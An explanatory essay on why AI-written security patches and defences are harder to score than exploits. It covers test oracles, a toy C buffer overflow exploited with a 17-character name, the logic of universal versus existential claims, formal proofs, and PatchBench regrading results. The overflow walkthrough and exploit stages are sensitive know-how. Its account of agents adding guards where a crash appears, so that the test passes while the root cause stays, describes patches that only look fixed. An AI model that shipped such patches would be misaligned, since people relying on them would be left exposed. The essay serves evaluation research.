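# Why defensive success is harder to score than offensive success in AI capability tests

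## What a test checks when an AI system attacks and when it defends

An AI cyber capability test measures how well an AI system does a computer security task, such as breaking into a server or repairing a flaw in a program. The assessor gives the AI system a target and some tools, usually a command line on an isolated computer. It runs commands, reads the output and tries again until it submits an answer or runs out of time. An automatic check, which software testers call an oracle, then marks the attempt as a success or a failure. The score is usually the share of attempts that pass, so its meaning depends almost entirely on what the oracle checks.

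The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual test formats. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model typically has to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, that it can reach only by exploiting a weakness. A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a range with 32 steps, from a first look around a corporate network to a full takeover. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. A benchmark is a fixed set of standard tasks that lets assessors compare models.

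Developers run these tests on their own models. Anthropic lists ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym among the tests in its system card (the document that a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Government institutes also test models, including those from other countries. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British institute and its American counterpart, covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Academics build many of the tests that others use. One of these, *ExploitGym* (2026), contains 898 tasks that start from real flaws in popular software, including the Linux kernel.

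Most of this testing concerns attack because offensive tests give direct evidence of whether a model has crossed the thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's member companies have each published a framework that commits them to extra safeguards once a model becomes dangerous enough. For cybersecurity, the thresholds mostly concern whether a model can help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or can carry out a whole attack without human help.

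An offence-only test measures how well a model can attack, but it reveals much less about whether the model leaves the world safer or more exposed. Attackers and defenders both need to find flaws, so AI companies also have to weigh what defenders gain. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the research organisation RAND, point out that offence-only tests leave out whatever help AI gives defenders. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argues that it is not predetermined whether AI tools will favour attack or defence, and that decisions about research and deployment can still shift the balance. Anyone who wants to shift it needs some measure of both attack and defence.

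Decisions about access to a model also require testing its defensive work. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic reasons that a user who receives only a patch or a security alert poses much less risk than a user with direct access to the model. That seems right, but the arrangement is worth having only if the patches and alerts are good, which someone has to check.

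### The flaw and the attack

Suppose warehouses log in to a server program to see their orders. The program is written in C, which leaves the programmer to check whether data fits into the memory reserved for it.

```c
struct session {
    char name[16];
    char is_admin;
};

void log_in(struct session *s, const char *input) {
    s->is_admin = 0;
    strcpy(s->name, input);
}
```

The 16 bytes called `name` are a buffer, memory that holds data temporarily. The next byte, `is_admin`, records whether the user is an administrator, with zero for no and anything else for yes. The function `strcpy` copies characters until it reaches the zero byte that marks the end of the text, without checking the buffer's length. If someone logs in with a 17-character name, the seventeenth character overwrites `is_admin`.

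A likely way to discover this is fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. Eventually the fuzzer sends a name of 5,000 letters. The copy overwrites `is_admin` and then memory that the server needs, so the server crashes. That name is a proof-of-concept input (PoC), which some competitions call a proof of vulnerability. A PoC shows that a flaw is real, often only by making the program crash. The crash is a nuisance to the server's owner, but it doesn't give the sender access to anything.

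An exploit is an input or program that uses a flaw to do something the system should not allow. A 17-character name is an exploit here because it makes the server treat the sender as an administrator.

To turn this into an attack test, the assessor puts a flag in a file that only administrators can open and gives the model the source code and a connection to the server. The model has to work out how the two fields are laid out in memory, send a suitable name, open the file and submit the text. The oracle compares that text with the flag. If they match, the model has obtained something it should not have, which proves the attack worked unless the flag leaked some other way. In *CWE-bench*, a benchmark from the company Collinear AI, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) call offensive success "self-certifying" for this reason.

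Real attack tests use more detailed versions of the same check. *BountyBench*, by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, requires an exploit to work on the flawed version of a program and fail on the repaired one, which ties the success to that flaw rather than to another one the model happened to find. Other tests give credit for partial progress. ExploitBench, which UK AISI and CAISI used on Kimi K3, scores a series of stages, each of which the model can demonstrate by doing it: reaching the faulty code and reproducing the crash, then reading and writing memory at will, then controlling the order in which the program runs its instructions, and finally running any code the attacker likes.

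Attack tests also have limits. The AI Security Institute warns that its ranges lack active defenders and don't penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm, so a success there does not establish that the model could break into a well-guarded company. It does show that the model succeeded against the target in the test. Defensive tests often cannot establish even that the tested system is secure, because however many it passes, a single attack they missed could still work.

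### The same flaw, from the defender's side

A defending model is given the server and asked to write a patch, a change to code meant to remove a flaw. The simplest oracle replays the PoC and passes the patch if the 5,000 letters no longer crash the server.

A one-line patch that refuses names of more than 1,000 characters would pass, but the 17-character exploit would still work. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written patches, starts from the concern that a patch that stops a single PoC may have only suppressed the crash, or may have broken the program for ordinary users. Before calling the server defended, an assessor would want answers to six questions.

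1. Does the patch remove the cause? The cause is a copy with no check on length, and a limit of 1,000 characters leaves it in place. The server may also make the same mistake elsewhere, say on its password-reset page. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues give the example of a file server where several pieces of code build a file path from whatever the user typed. An attacker needs one of them to read files outside the shared folder, and a defender has to find and fix them all.

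2. Does everything else still work? A regression is something that worked before a change and no longer works after it. Switching off log-ins would remove the flaw and the server's purpose along with it. A quieter case is a patch that limits names to 12 characters and locks out every warehouse with a longer one. The project's existing tests will catch that only if one of them happens to log in with a long name.

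3. Did the change add a new flaw? Meta, introducing its patching benchmark AutoPatchBench in April 2025, walked through a similar bug with an eight-byte buffer. The repair there copies only as many characters as fit and then adds the zero byte. On the warehouse server, the same repair keeps the first 15 characters of a name and drops the rest. The overflow is gone. But suppose two customers log in as "north-warehouse1" and "north-warehouse2". These names have 16 characters each and used to work, more or less by luck, because the final zero landed in an `is_admin` byte that was already zero. After the patch the server stores both as "north-warehouse", and if it files orders under the stored name, each customer can see what the other buys. No crash will ever reveal this. (A better patch makes the buffer one byte longer and refuses any name that does not fit.)

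4. Will the maintainers take it? Maintainers are the people responsible for a program's code, and they can turn down a working patch because it is hard to read, or leave it unread because they have no time. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, an account of a pilot in which departments used AI models to search their own public code, has the line "Finding isn't the same as fixing". The departments still had to rank the findings, review them and get the repairs through a process designed around people.

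5. Is it installed? A patch in the project's code protects nobody until the operators of the servers install the new version. Anthropic, introducing its June 2026 article *Measuring LLMs' Impact on N-day Exploits*, attributes a large fraction of real-world harm to N-days, flaws that are already public but that only some devices have a patch for.

6. Did it prevent harm? Suppose every operator installs the patch within a week. If no attacker was ever going to look at this server, the patch prevented nothing. If an attacker did try the long name, failed, and got in with a stolen password instead, it prevented very little. To know, one would have to observe the attack that would have happened without the patch.

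Benchmarks can turn the first two questions into code, at least roughly, and sometimes part of the third. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues write their rule as a product:

R = S × F

A patch scores 1 if it blocks the assessors' exploits for the flaws in the task and the program still passes its functionality tests. Otherwise it scores 0, so a patch that blocks every exploit by breaking the program scores the same as no patch.

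Zhang and colleagues use a similar pair of conditions. After the patch, the exploit must fail and a set of health checks must still pass. These checks test single pieces of code, the pieces working together, and the running server and its database. One of their tasks involves a flaw unrelated to memory or crashes. In Lunary, a platform for AI developers, a logged-in user could delete another user's project because the code never checked who was making the request. A successful patch added a condition to the delete command, limiting it to the user's own organisation.

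Meta's benchmark first rebuilds the patched program and replays the input that caused the crash. Because a patch can stop the crash and still break the program's intended behaviour, the benchmark then runs two more checks. It fuzzes the patched program again, and it runs that program alongside a version that human developers repaired, comparing the values the two hold in memory over many inputs.

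None of these oracles covers the last three questions, because a sealed test environment has no maintainers with a backlog, no operators who postpone updates and no attackers choosing among targets.

### Other kinds of defence

Repairing code is only part of a defender's work. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which presents joint work with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, lists three ways AI could help: hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating responses. The tests fall into roughly the same three groups, and in each the assessor measures a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the one that matters.

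| Defensive task | What the defender wants | Usual proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing flaws | The flaw is gone and the program still does its job | The PoC no longer crashes the program, and the existing tests pass |
| Detecting intrusions | Staff learn of a real attack in time to stop it | The system's alerts agree with the labels on recorded activity that assessors have sorted into attacks and harmless events |
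| Running a defended network | Attackers fail while users keep their service | During a timed exercise, the services keep answering and the opposing side captures few flags |

The table doesn't include finding flaws, although defenders do a great deal of it. When Anthropic set out to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 more useful to defenders, it chose to work on finding flaws, patching them, and probing simulated infrastructure for weaknesses. But assessors can score the discovery of a flaw the way they score an attack. In Zhang and colleagues' detection task, the model submits an exploit, which can pass by working on the current version of the program and failing on a repaired one. A high score on such a task is evidence of a skill that defenders and attackers both need, but it doesn't show that the model can repair the flaws it finds.

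In a detection test, a monitoring program might read the warehouse server's log and raise an alert at the 17-character name. The assessor labeled this an attack, so the alert counts as correct. But a recorded log can't show whether anybody would read the alert before the intruder had copied the orders.

Running a defended network comes closest to a real contest. In an attack/defence capture-the-flag event, each team keeps its own flawed services running and repairs them while trying to break into everyone else's. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) uses this format to compare AI agents in both roles under identical conditions. Sperisen and colleagues want assessors of offensive ability to move towards environments with active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They concede that such environments cost much more to build and that the outcome depends on the defenders' skill. A defender's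 result also depends on the attacker's skill, so a defender that loses no flags may have been good or may have met a weak attacker.

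## The argument from logic: one working attack settles the matter, no set of tests does

A defender that loses no flags in a contest has survived the attacks its opponents tried, but this doesn't show that it would survive the ones they didn't try. Running the contest better can't prove that either, because the claim covers every possible attack and a contest can test only some of them.

Let I be the set of all inputs that anyone could send to the warehouse server, and let B(x) mean that input x does something the server should not allow. To claim that an attacker can break the server is to claim:

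∃x ∈ I : B(x)

The symbol ∃ means "there exists", and logicians call this kind of claim existential. The 17-character name is one such x. Once somebody has logged in with it and become an administrator, the claim is true, no matter how many other names fail.

Claiming that a patch is right takes two statements, and both begin with "for all" (∀):

∀x ∈ I : ¬B′(x)

∀x ∈ L : P′(x) = P*(x)

B′ is the patched server's version of B, so the upper line means that no input gets past the patch. L is the set of legitimate inputs, P′(x) is what the patched server does with x, and P*(x) is what it should do. Both lines are universal claims, so a single input that violates either one shows that the patch fails. If an assessor tries a thousand inputs and finds no violation, both claims remain unproven for all other inputs.

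If I were small enough, the assessor could try every input. But the server accepts about 3 × 10³⁸ possible names of exactly 16 characters, and trying them all at a billion a second would take some 10²² years. So assessors sample, usually by fuzzing. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) counts fuzzing and ordinary testing among the methods that support only existential statements, since they observe only some of a program's possible runs. Its example is Suricata, an intrusion detection program. Developers had fuzzed it for years when a careful reader of the code found a one-line division by zero that could have let an attacker shut it down.

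Showing that a patch preserves legitimate behaviour is no easier. According to *DeepDiff* (2026), which presents a method for checking security patches, one legitimate input that the patched program handles differently is enough to show that its function has changed, as with the repair that merged two customers' accounts. Testers find the change only if somebody thinks to try such an input.

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sees the same mismatch in how researchers judge papers on attacking and protecting AI models. An attack paper succeeds if it breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions. Reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and datasets, and against attackers who adapt, without making the model less useful. In Zhang's words, "defensive claims are implicitly universal, whereas attack claims need only be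 existential". Among the papers cited by 16 literature reviews, Zhang counted 644 on attack and 518 on defence. In the cited papers from USENIX Security, a security conference, attacks outnumber defences 3.5 to 1, but at NeurIPS, an AI conference, defences are slightly ahead. The logic is the same at both conferences, so it can't fully explain the overall gap, and the habits of reviewers and authors must matter too.

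### Herley on countermeasures that no observation can remove

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, starts from this asymmetry and reaches a less obvious conclusion, about claims that a countermeasure is necessary.

Herley considers all the things that might protect an asset, such as every possible password for a bank account. He uses Y for the ones that will avoid bad outcomes. He doesn't define a bad outcome, and assumes only that people recognise one when it happens.

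A prediction with no deadline can be confirmed but not refuted. If someone claims that thieves will guess a six-character password, one theft proves them right, but after any number of years without a theft they can still say it hasn't happened yet. Herley reports using a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't refute the claim.

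So nobody can observe that a password belongs to Y, because membership depends on the entire future. Herley calls such a set untestable.

Suppose an expert claims that some property X is necessary for security, meaning that every secure system has X. Refuting this claim would require finding a secure system that lacks X. But nobody can observe that a system is secure, so no observation can refute the claim. By contrast, a single successful attack on a system with X refutes the claim that X is sufficient for security, meaning that every system with X is secure.

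A consultant might insist that the warehouse server's log-in code needs a length check. The owner has instead put a filter in front of the server that drops long names, which may work just as well. To prove the consultant wrong, the owner would have to show that the filtered server is secure, and running it without incident can't show that, however long it lasts.

Herley adds that people easily mistake a sufficient condition for a necessary one, because the same evidence fits both. For example, random passwords of more than 40 characters resist guessing. Every short password that a thief guesses is consistent with that claim, but also with the much stronger claim that only such long, random passwords resist guessing. People who make this mistake about many rules at once can end up with a set that nobody can follow. A user with a separate 40-bit random password for each of 100 accounts must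 remember 4,525 random bits, which Herley compares to memorising 1,362 digits of π.

As a result, a new attack can justify adding a countermeasure, but no observation can justify removing one. Dekker (2025), in *Uncertainty in Security*, thinks countermeasures are accumulating this way on a large scale, and notes that the best-known American security framework grew from about 400 controls to about 1,200. Dekker also explains that the framework was expanded to cover new kinds of work, such as recovering from an attack, which makes its growth weaker evidence of this accumulation. Some of the additions may be worth having.

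Herley considers avoiding this problem by replacing "secure" with a list of goals, much as benchmarks do. Anyone can check whether a patch blocks the listed exploits and passes the listed tests. A later attack can show that the goals were not enough, but nobody can show by observation that a patch that misses one of them is secure anyway. The ratchet therefore applies to the list too, because observation can justify adding goals but not removing them.

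The weaker claim that a measure improves security is also hard to disprove. If people with the measure fare no better than people without it, its supporters can reply that lifeboats make no difference until a ship sinks. Herley proposes stating in advance when the measure should make a visible difference. A patching test does this when it names the exploits that the patch has to stop. The claim that the patch works can then be disproved, but the result covers only those exploits.

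*Practicing a Science of Security* disputes the premise that refutation is what matters. It describes falsification as a simplistic idea of how to evaluate evidence, based on an outdated picture of science. The objection has some merit, because if thieves were trying to guess a password, fifteen years without a successful guess are some evidence that it is strong. Herley shows that no such observation is decisive, but many of them could still be informative.

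### A floor and a ceiling

A model that breaks into 40% of the targets in a test can break into at least 40% of them. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe such results as lower bounds, because a better way of using the same model may reveal more. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. That was a correct lower bound, but far below what the model could do. When another project, Naptime, gave the same model a different set-up, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

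Defence scores, by contrast, tend to be too high. A patch is plausible if it passes every automatic check the assessor runs, and correct if it removes the cause of the flaw and preserves the intended behaviour. If the checks are fair, every correct patch is plausible, but some plausible patches are wrong. So when 40% of a model's patches pass, at most 40% are correct, and adding checks can only lower the pass rate or leave it unchanged.

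The lower bound doesn't hold if the model found the flag in a leaked file instead of breaking in. A check that rejects correct patches, for example because it requires the exact wording of an error message, invalidates the upper bound.

The ceiling also applies only to the patches that the model wrote. With better tools it might have written more good ones, just as GPT-4 Turbo produced more exploits. As a measure of the model's ability to defend, a score of 40% could therefore be too high or too low. Lenient checks raise it, a poor set-up lowers it, and we can't tell from the score alone which effect is larger. An attack score of 40% can only be too low, so equal scores on attack and defence don't mean that the model is equally good at both.

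### When several conditions have to hold together

Most patching tests check only part of what a defence needs, and the missing parts can matter more than one would guess. Suppose that a patch has a 90% chance of meeting each of five conditions: it removes the cause, keeps the software working, adds no new flaw, wins the maintainers' approval and reaches the affected servers. If the conditions are independent, so that meeting one makes the others neither more nor less likely, the chances multiply:

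0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

About 41% of the patches fail at least one of the five conditions, although each condition looks nearly solved on its own. A test that covers only the cause and the software's function would give a pass rate of 81%. For 90% of patches to meet all five conditions, each condition would have to hold about 98% of the time.

An attack also has to meet several conditions. The exploit has to reach the faulty code, overwrite the right memory and open the right file. But the model gets the flag only after meeting all of them, so a model that captures 59% of the flags has met every condition in 59% of the tasks, and that score doesn't need to be multiplied by a success rate for each condition.

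Real conditions are rarely independent, and correlation between them can greatly change the share of patches that meet all five. If the same 10% of patches fail every condition, 90% succeed. If every failure falls on a different patch, the five 10% failure rates add up and only half succeed. The separate rates therefore show only that the joint rate is between 50% and 90%. Correlation could plausibly raise or lower the joint rate. A model that really understands the code will probably both fix the flaw and keep the program working. But a patch that refuses more names is more likely to stop the attack and also more likely to lock out a customer.

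*Why LLMs Fail* (2026) examined roughly 320 AI-written security patches and found that 24.8% were fully correct by the study's tests. On scales from 0 to 1, the patches averaged 0.832 for functionality and 0.251 for security. Multiplying the two averages would have predicted a fully correct rate of about 21%. The actual rate is close to its upper limit, the security average, so nearly every patch that fixed the flaw also kept the program working, and fixing the flaw was the bottleneck. The study reports a correlation of 0.267 between the two scores and calls it not significant, but a correlation of that size across 320 independent patches would be significant by a wide margin. Several patches for the same flaw may not count as independent. Either way, there is no sign of a trade-off between functionality and security.

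### What a clean run of tests is worth

A finite set of tests cannot prove a universal claim, but it may still support a claim about how often something fails. Let p be the failure rate. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 such trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

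*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to tests that try to draw harmful answers out of AI models. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the rate of harmful answers is below 0.57% with 95% confidence, and 2,100 prompts with the same result lower the bound to 0.14%.

A single failure doesn't refute a claim about a rate, and a clean run can be stronger evidence about that rate than a failure. Kaur compares a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time with one that does so 0.5% of the time. Over 520 prompts, the worse model should produce about five harmful answers and the better one between two and three. A run with none favours the better model by almost 14 to 1. A run with exactly one also favours the better model, by about 7 to 1, since both should have produced more.

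All of this assumes that the trials resemble the inputs that will arrive in real use, but an attacker can choose inputs that don't. For example, the bad patch refuses names of more than 1,000 characters. An assessor sends the patched server 3,000 random names of 1,001 to 10,000 characters, and it never crashes. By the rule of three, the failure rate for names of that kind is below 0.1%. The attacker then sends the 17-character name and gets in every time. Kaur makes the general point that a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the real failure rate if the failures all lie in a region that the test hardly ever samples and that real inputs nearly always come from.

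Running more random tests helps little when a flaw has a specific trigger. *Testing*, a paper on the limits of testing for security, describes a system with hidden code that hands over control when it receives the phrase "attack at dawn". A tester who tries random strings of lowercase letters and spaces, all of the right length, has about one chance in 10²⁰ of hitting the phrase on each try, while the person who planted the code needs only one try. An accidental bug can be just as hard to hit at random and still be easy to trigger for an attacker who has read the code.

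In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham compare designing security protocols to programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Ordinary reliability testing, by contrast, assumes that faults occur by chance.

Attackers have an advantage even when they search at random. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours can expect to find one. A defender who tests for ten million hours will find about 10,000, but there is only a 1% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. The 1% figure assumes that all the bugs are equally hard to find. If both sides tend to find the same easy ones first, the defender's chances are much better.

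Assessors can also hire people to choose inputs the way a real attacker would. Kaur warns against counting their attempts as separate trials. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the answer to the last, has run one trial, though it can be a very informative one. Suppose a campaign like this succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is acceptable rise ninefold. In Kaur's example, a fixed set aimed at a one-in-a-thousand failure would need about 4,400 prompts to shift the odds as much. To calculate the ninefold shift, assessors have to know both the 90% and the 10%. They could estimate the 90% for a patching test by giving the same attackers some servers with known flaws and recording how often the attackers get in.

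### "This model cannot attack" is universal too

Existential and universal claims can each be about either attack or defence. A developer that wants to release a model may claim that it cannot carry out a serious attack, which means that no prompt, tool or extra training would ever enable it to do so. GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 100% shows how wrong such a claim can be. *Safety Cases* (2024), which examines how developers might argue that their systems are safe, concludes that an argument from inability needs a large margin of safety, since later improvements in tooling are hard to rule out. A model that only just fails the test lacks that margin, unlike GPT-2, a weak early model.

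Defenders also often make existential claims, such as "there is a flaw in this file" or "there is an intruder on this machine". A defender can catch an intruder with a single alarm that somebody acts on, so an intruder who wants to stay hidden has to get past every alarm.

| Claim | Form | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can break this server | Some input works | One working exploit |
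| The model cannot break this server | No input that it could produce works | A proof, or trying everything |
| This patch is wrong | Some input gets past it, or some legitimate input misbehaves | One such input |
| This patch is right | No input gets past it, and every legitimate input behaves | A proof, or trying everything |
| The model can write a correct patch | Some patch that it writes is right | One patch, plus whatever it takes to show that the patch is right |

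A difference between the sides remains in the last row. Both "can attack" and "can patch" are claims that something exists. But running an exploit shows that it works, while a patch succeeds only if a universal claim about it is true. So the asymmetry is between kinds of claim, and tests of defensive ability involve the harder kind more often.

Defenders don't necessarily do worse in practice. *Cybersecurity AI* analyses matches in which AI agents both attacked and defended. The gap between breaking in and defending was not statistically significant when defenders also had to keep their services running or, on the strictest measure, keep intruders out as well.

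### Exploits that work some of the time

"One working attack settles the matter" also makes attacks sound more uniform than they are. A crash and full control of a machine can both count as success, depending on the attacker's goal, so ExploitBench gives credit in stages. Even an exploit that gives full control may be unreliable, because many systems randomize their memory layout and the attacker has to guess where things are.

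If an exploit works on 5% of attempts and crashes the server on the rest, an attacker who can try 50 times has a 92% chance of getting in. If the owner investigates after three crashes and blocks the attacker, the chance is 14%. An attacker can break into the server in both cases, but the owner has much less reason to worry in the second.

*The worst truism in information security* makes a similar complaint about the saying that attackers need to succeed only once. Sandboxing, which confines a program so that breaking into it gives access to little else, can force an attacker to chain several flaws. If an attack has three steps and each works half the time, the whole attack works one time in eight, so multiplying the odds hurts the attacker here rather than the defender. Detection and a quick response also limit how long a successful intruder has. None of these measures removes a flaw, so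 a test that checks only whether an exploit exists would miss their benefit.

A working attack also proves a weakness only under the conditions of the test. Zhang notes that some attacks that reconstruct private training data work best when the target model processes one example at a time, which real systems seldom do.

### Proving a defence

Proof, as well as testing, can support a universal claim. Mathematicians prove statements about infinitely many numbers without checking them one by one, and programmers can prove statements about every input to a program in the same way. In formal verification, they write down precisely what a program must do, describe the program in a mathematical language, and construct a proof that a computer can check. For the warehouse server, they could prove that the log-in function never writes outside the memory reserved for the name, whether someone types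 any of the 3 × 10³⁸ names or a longer one.

This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can establish that a defence works. But in Böhme's account, the proof establishes only that particular properties hold in a particular model of the system if particular assumptions are true. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, trace the limit to the difference between deduction and observation. A theorem follows with certainty from its premises, but only observation of a real machine can show whether the premises describe it.

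The operating-system kernel seL4, for example, has 8,700 lines of code, and its developers wrote 200,000 lines of proof, which established among other things that programs could not read each other's secrets. Some years later, researchers described Spectre, an attack that works out secrets from tiny differences in processor timing. As Böhme tells it, Spectre violated seL4's guarantee of confidentiality. The proof contained no mistake, but its model left out timing.

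Proofs seem to keep flaws out of the parts they cover. *The HACMS program*, a paper on using formal methods against exploitable bugs, describes how the researcher John Regehr tested C compilers, which turn C code into machine instructions, with randomly generated input and found 325 bugs. The bugs he found in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, were in a part that the proof did not cover and in the model of the hardware. In six years of processor time, the tests found none of the middle-stage errors in CompCert that they found in every other compiler.

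A case from April 2026 follows the same pattern, with AI on both sides. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean, a language that checks every step of a proof by computer. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes an attack on lean-zip by Anthropic's Claude, which was not told that the code had a proof. Over 105 million fuzzing runs found no memory flaws in the proved code, but they led to a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on, and to a crash in the part of lean-zip that reads archive headers, about which nobody had proved anything. A 156-byte file could trigger either one.

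One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. No set of tests could have established that. But the theorem covers only files that lean-zip compressed, so it doesn't apply to a file that an attacker writes by hand.

The checker can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates a bug that made Lean accept a short, invalid proof of the theorem, whose real proof in Lean takes 13 million lines. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

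Herley points out that if a proof wrongly assumes attackers can't do something, a successful attack will reveal the mistake. But no observation will reveal that a proof has wrongly assumed they *can* do something, such as get hold of the file of scrambled passwords, so the defender keeps up protection that may be unnecessary.

Böhme proposes treating a proof as one step in a loop. After proving a system secure, its developers attack the real system, add to the model whatever the attack exposed, and prove it again. Each round takes a lot of work if people write the proofs; seL4 needed about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. AI is making the proofs easier to write. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a process that translates working cryptographic code into Lean and uses AI systems to help prove it correct. This suits cryptographic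 code because mathematicians have already defined what it should compute. For most software nobody has written such a definition. On the warehouse server, for example, someone would first have to decide whether a customer with a 16-character name should be able to log in.

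## Experiments that regrade AI-written patches with stricter checks

Without a written specification of exactly what a program should do, nobody can prove that a patch to it is correct, so assessors must rely on tests. They can find out how much a test misses by regrading the patches that passed it, either with stricter tests or by asking experts to read the code.

Researchers were regrading machine-written patches before language models could write them. GenProg, an early automatic repair program, copied, moved and deleted lines of faulty code until the result passed the project's tests. In 2015 Zichao Qi and colleagues re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar programs and found nearly all of them wrong. Most had the same effect as deleting part of the program, which passes every test if no test uses that part. Since then, researchers have distinguished plausible patches, which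 pass the tests, from correct ones.

### A guard in the wrong place

When a program crashes, it can print a stack trace, a list of the functions that were running. *PatchBench*, a September 2026 paper from the University of Maryland, reports that AI agents tend to patch one of these functions, wherever the error came from. An older benchmark that checked patches only against the PoC included 92 flaws that human developers had fixed outside the functions on the trace. In 64% of these cases, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, changed a function on the trace anyway, and the crash stopped.

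The team's main example comes from mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. In mruby, a compiler translates a program into simple instructions, and a virtual machine carries them out. The two have to agree on how to pass a function its arguments, the values it works on. If there are 14 or fewer, the compiler puts each one in its own slot. If there are 15 or more, it packs them into an array, a single object that holds a list, which takes up one slot. The virtual machine uses the number of arguments to decide which arrangement to expect.

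The flaw affects a kind of assignment that adds two values to the ordinary arguments. Thirteen ordinary arguments therefore make 15 in total, which the compiler should pack into an array. But one line in the compiler compares the count with 14 instead of 13, so the compiler leaves them unpacked. Because the total is 15, the virtual machine still treats the first value as the address of an array. It then reads memory it shouldn't access, and the program crashes.

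The human developers corrected the condition in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check in the virtual machine, where the crash appeared, to ensure the first value is an array. The PoC no longer crashes mruby, so the agent has fixed the flaw by the older benchmark's rule.

But the compiler still passes arguments in the wrong form. Several routines in the virtual machine read arguments, and the agent guarded only one of them, so a similar assignment to part of an array still reads out of bounds. The guard also fails if the first loose value is itself an array. The virtual machine then unpacks that array as if it were the whole argument list, and the program continues with the wrong data and shows no error.

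### How PatchBench grades a patch

The Maryland team built 213 tasks around flaws like this one, from 32 projects in C and C++. In every task, the repair belongs outside the functions on the stack trace. The team moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and altered the surrounding code, mainly so that an agent couldn't repeat a fix it had memorised. They also prepared a reference patch for each task by hand, starting from the developers' fix, checking that it removed the cause, and taking out unrelated changes.

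The agent receives the code, the PoC and the crash report. Its instructions are to fix the root cause, but the only test command they include replays the PoC.

Grading patches more strictly requires more test inputs, which the team generated with two kinds of fuzzing. A directed fuzzer starts from the proof-of-concept input, follows the same path through the program and then branches off, so it tends to produce crashes similar to the original. An ordinary fuzzer explores the program more widely. In ten minutes per task, the directed fuzzer found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw and the ordinary one found 4. A benchmark that uses only an ordinary fuzzer therefore tests patches against far fewer variants of the attack.

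The team then ran every input on two versions of the program, one with the flaw and one with the reference patch. An input that crashed only the flawed version went into the crashing set, and an input that crashed neither went into the benign set. With these sets in hand, the benchmark applies four checks to an agent's patch:

1. No input in the crashing set may cause a memory error.
2. No input in the benign set may cause one either.
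3. On benign inputs, the program must produce the same output as the version with the reference patch.
4. The program must pass every unit test that the reference version passes. (A unit test is a small test of one piece of code, which the project's own developers wrote.)

The first check concerns security. *PatchBench* groups the other three as semantic validation, which tests whether the program still does what it should. An agent solves a task only if its patch passes all four checks.

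### What the stricter checks did to the scores

The team tested 11 agents. Eight were general coding agents: Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and several versions of OpenHands, an open-source agent that works with models from different companies. The other three, Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck, had taken the top three places in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition in automatic bug-finding and patching that the American military research agency DARPA held from 2023 to 2025. Six of the 11 show the pattern:

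| Agent | Stops the original PoC | Passes the security check | Passes the semantic checks | Solves the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
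| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% |

On average, the 11 agents stopped the original crash in 83.1% of tasks but solved only 45.3%. Grading patches only by whether the proof of concept still causes the crash therefore makes the solve rate look 1.83 times as high as it is.

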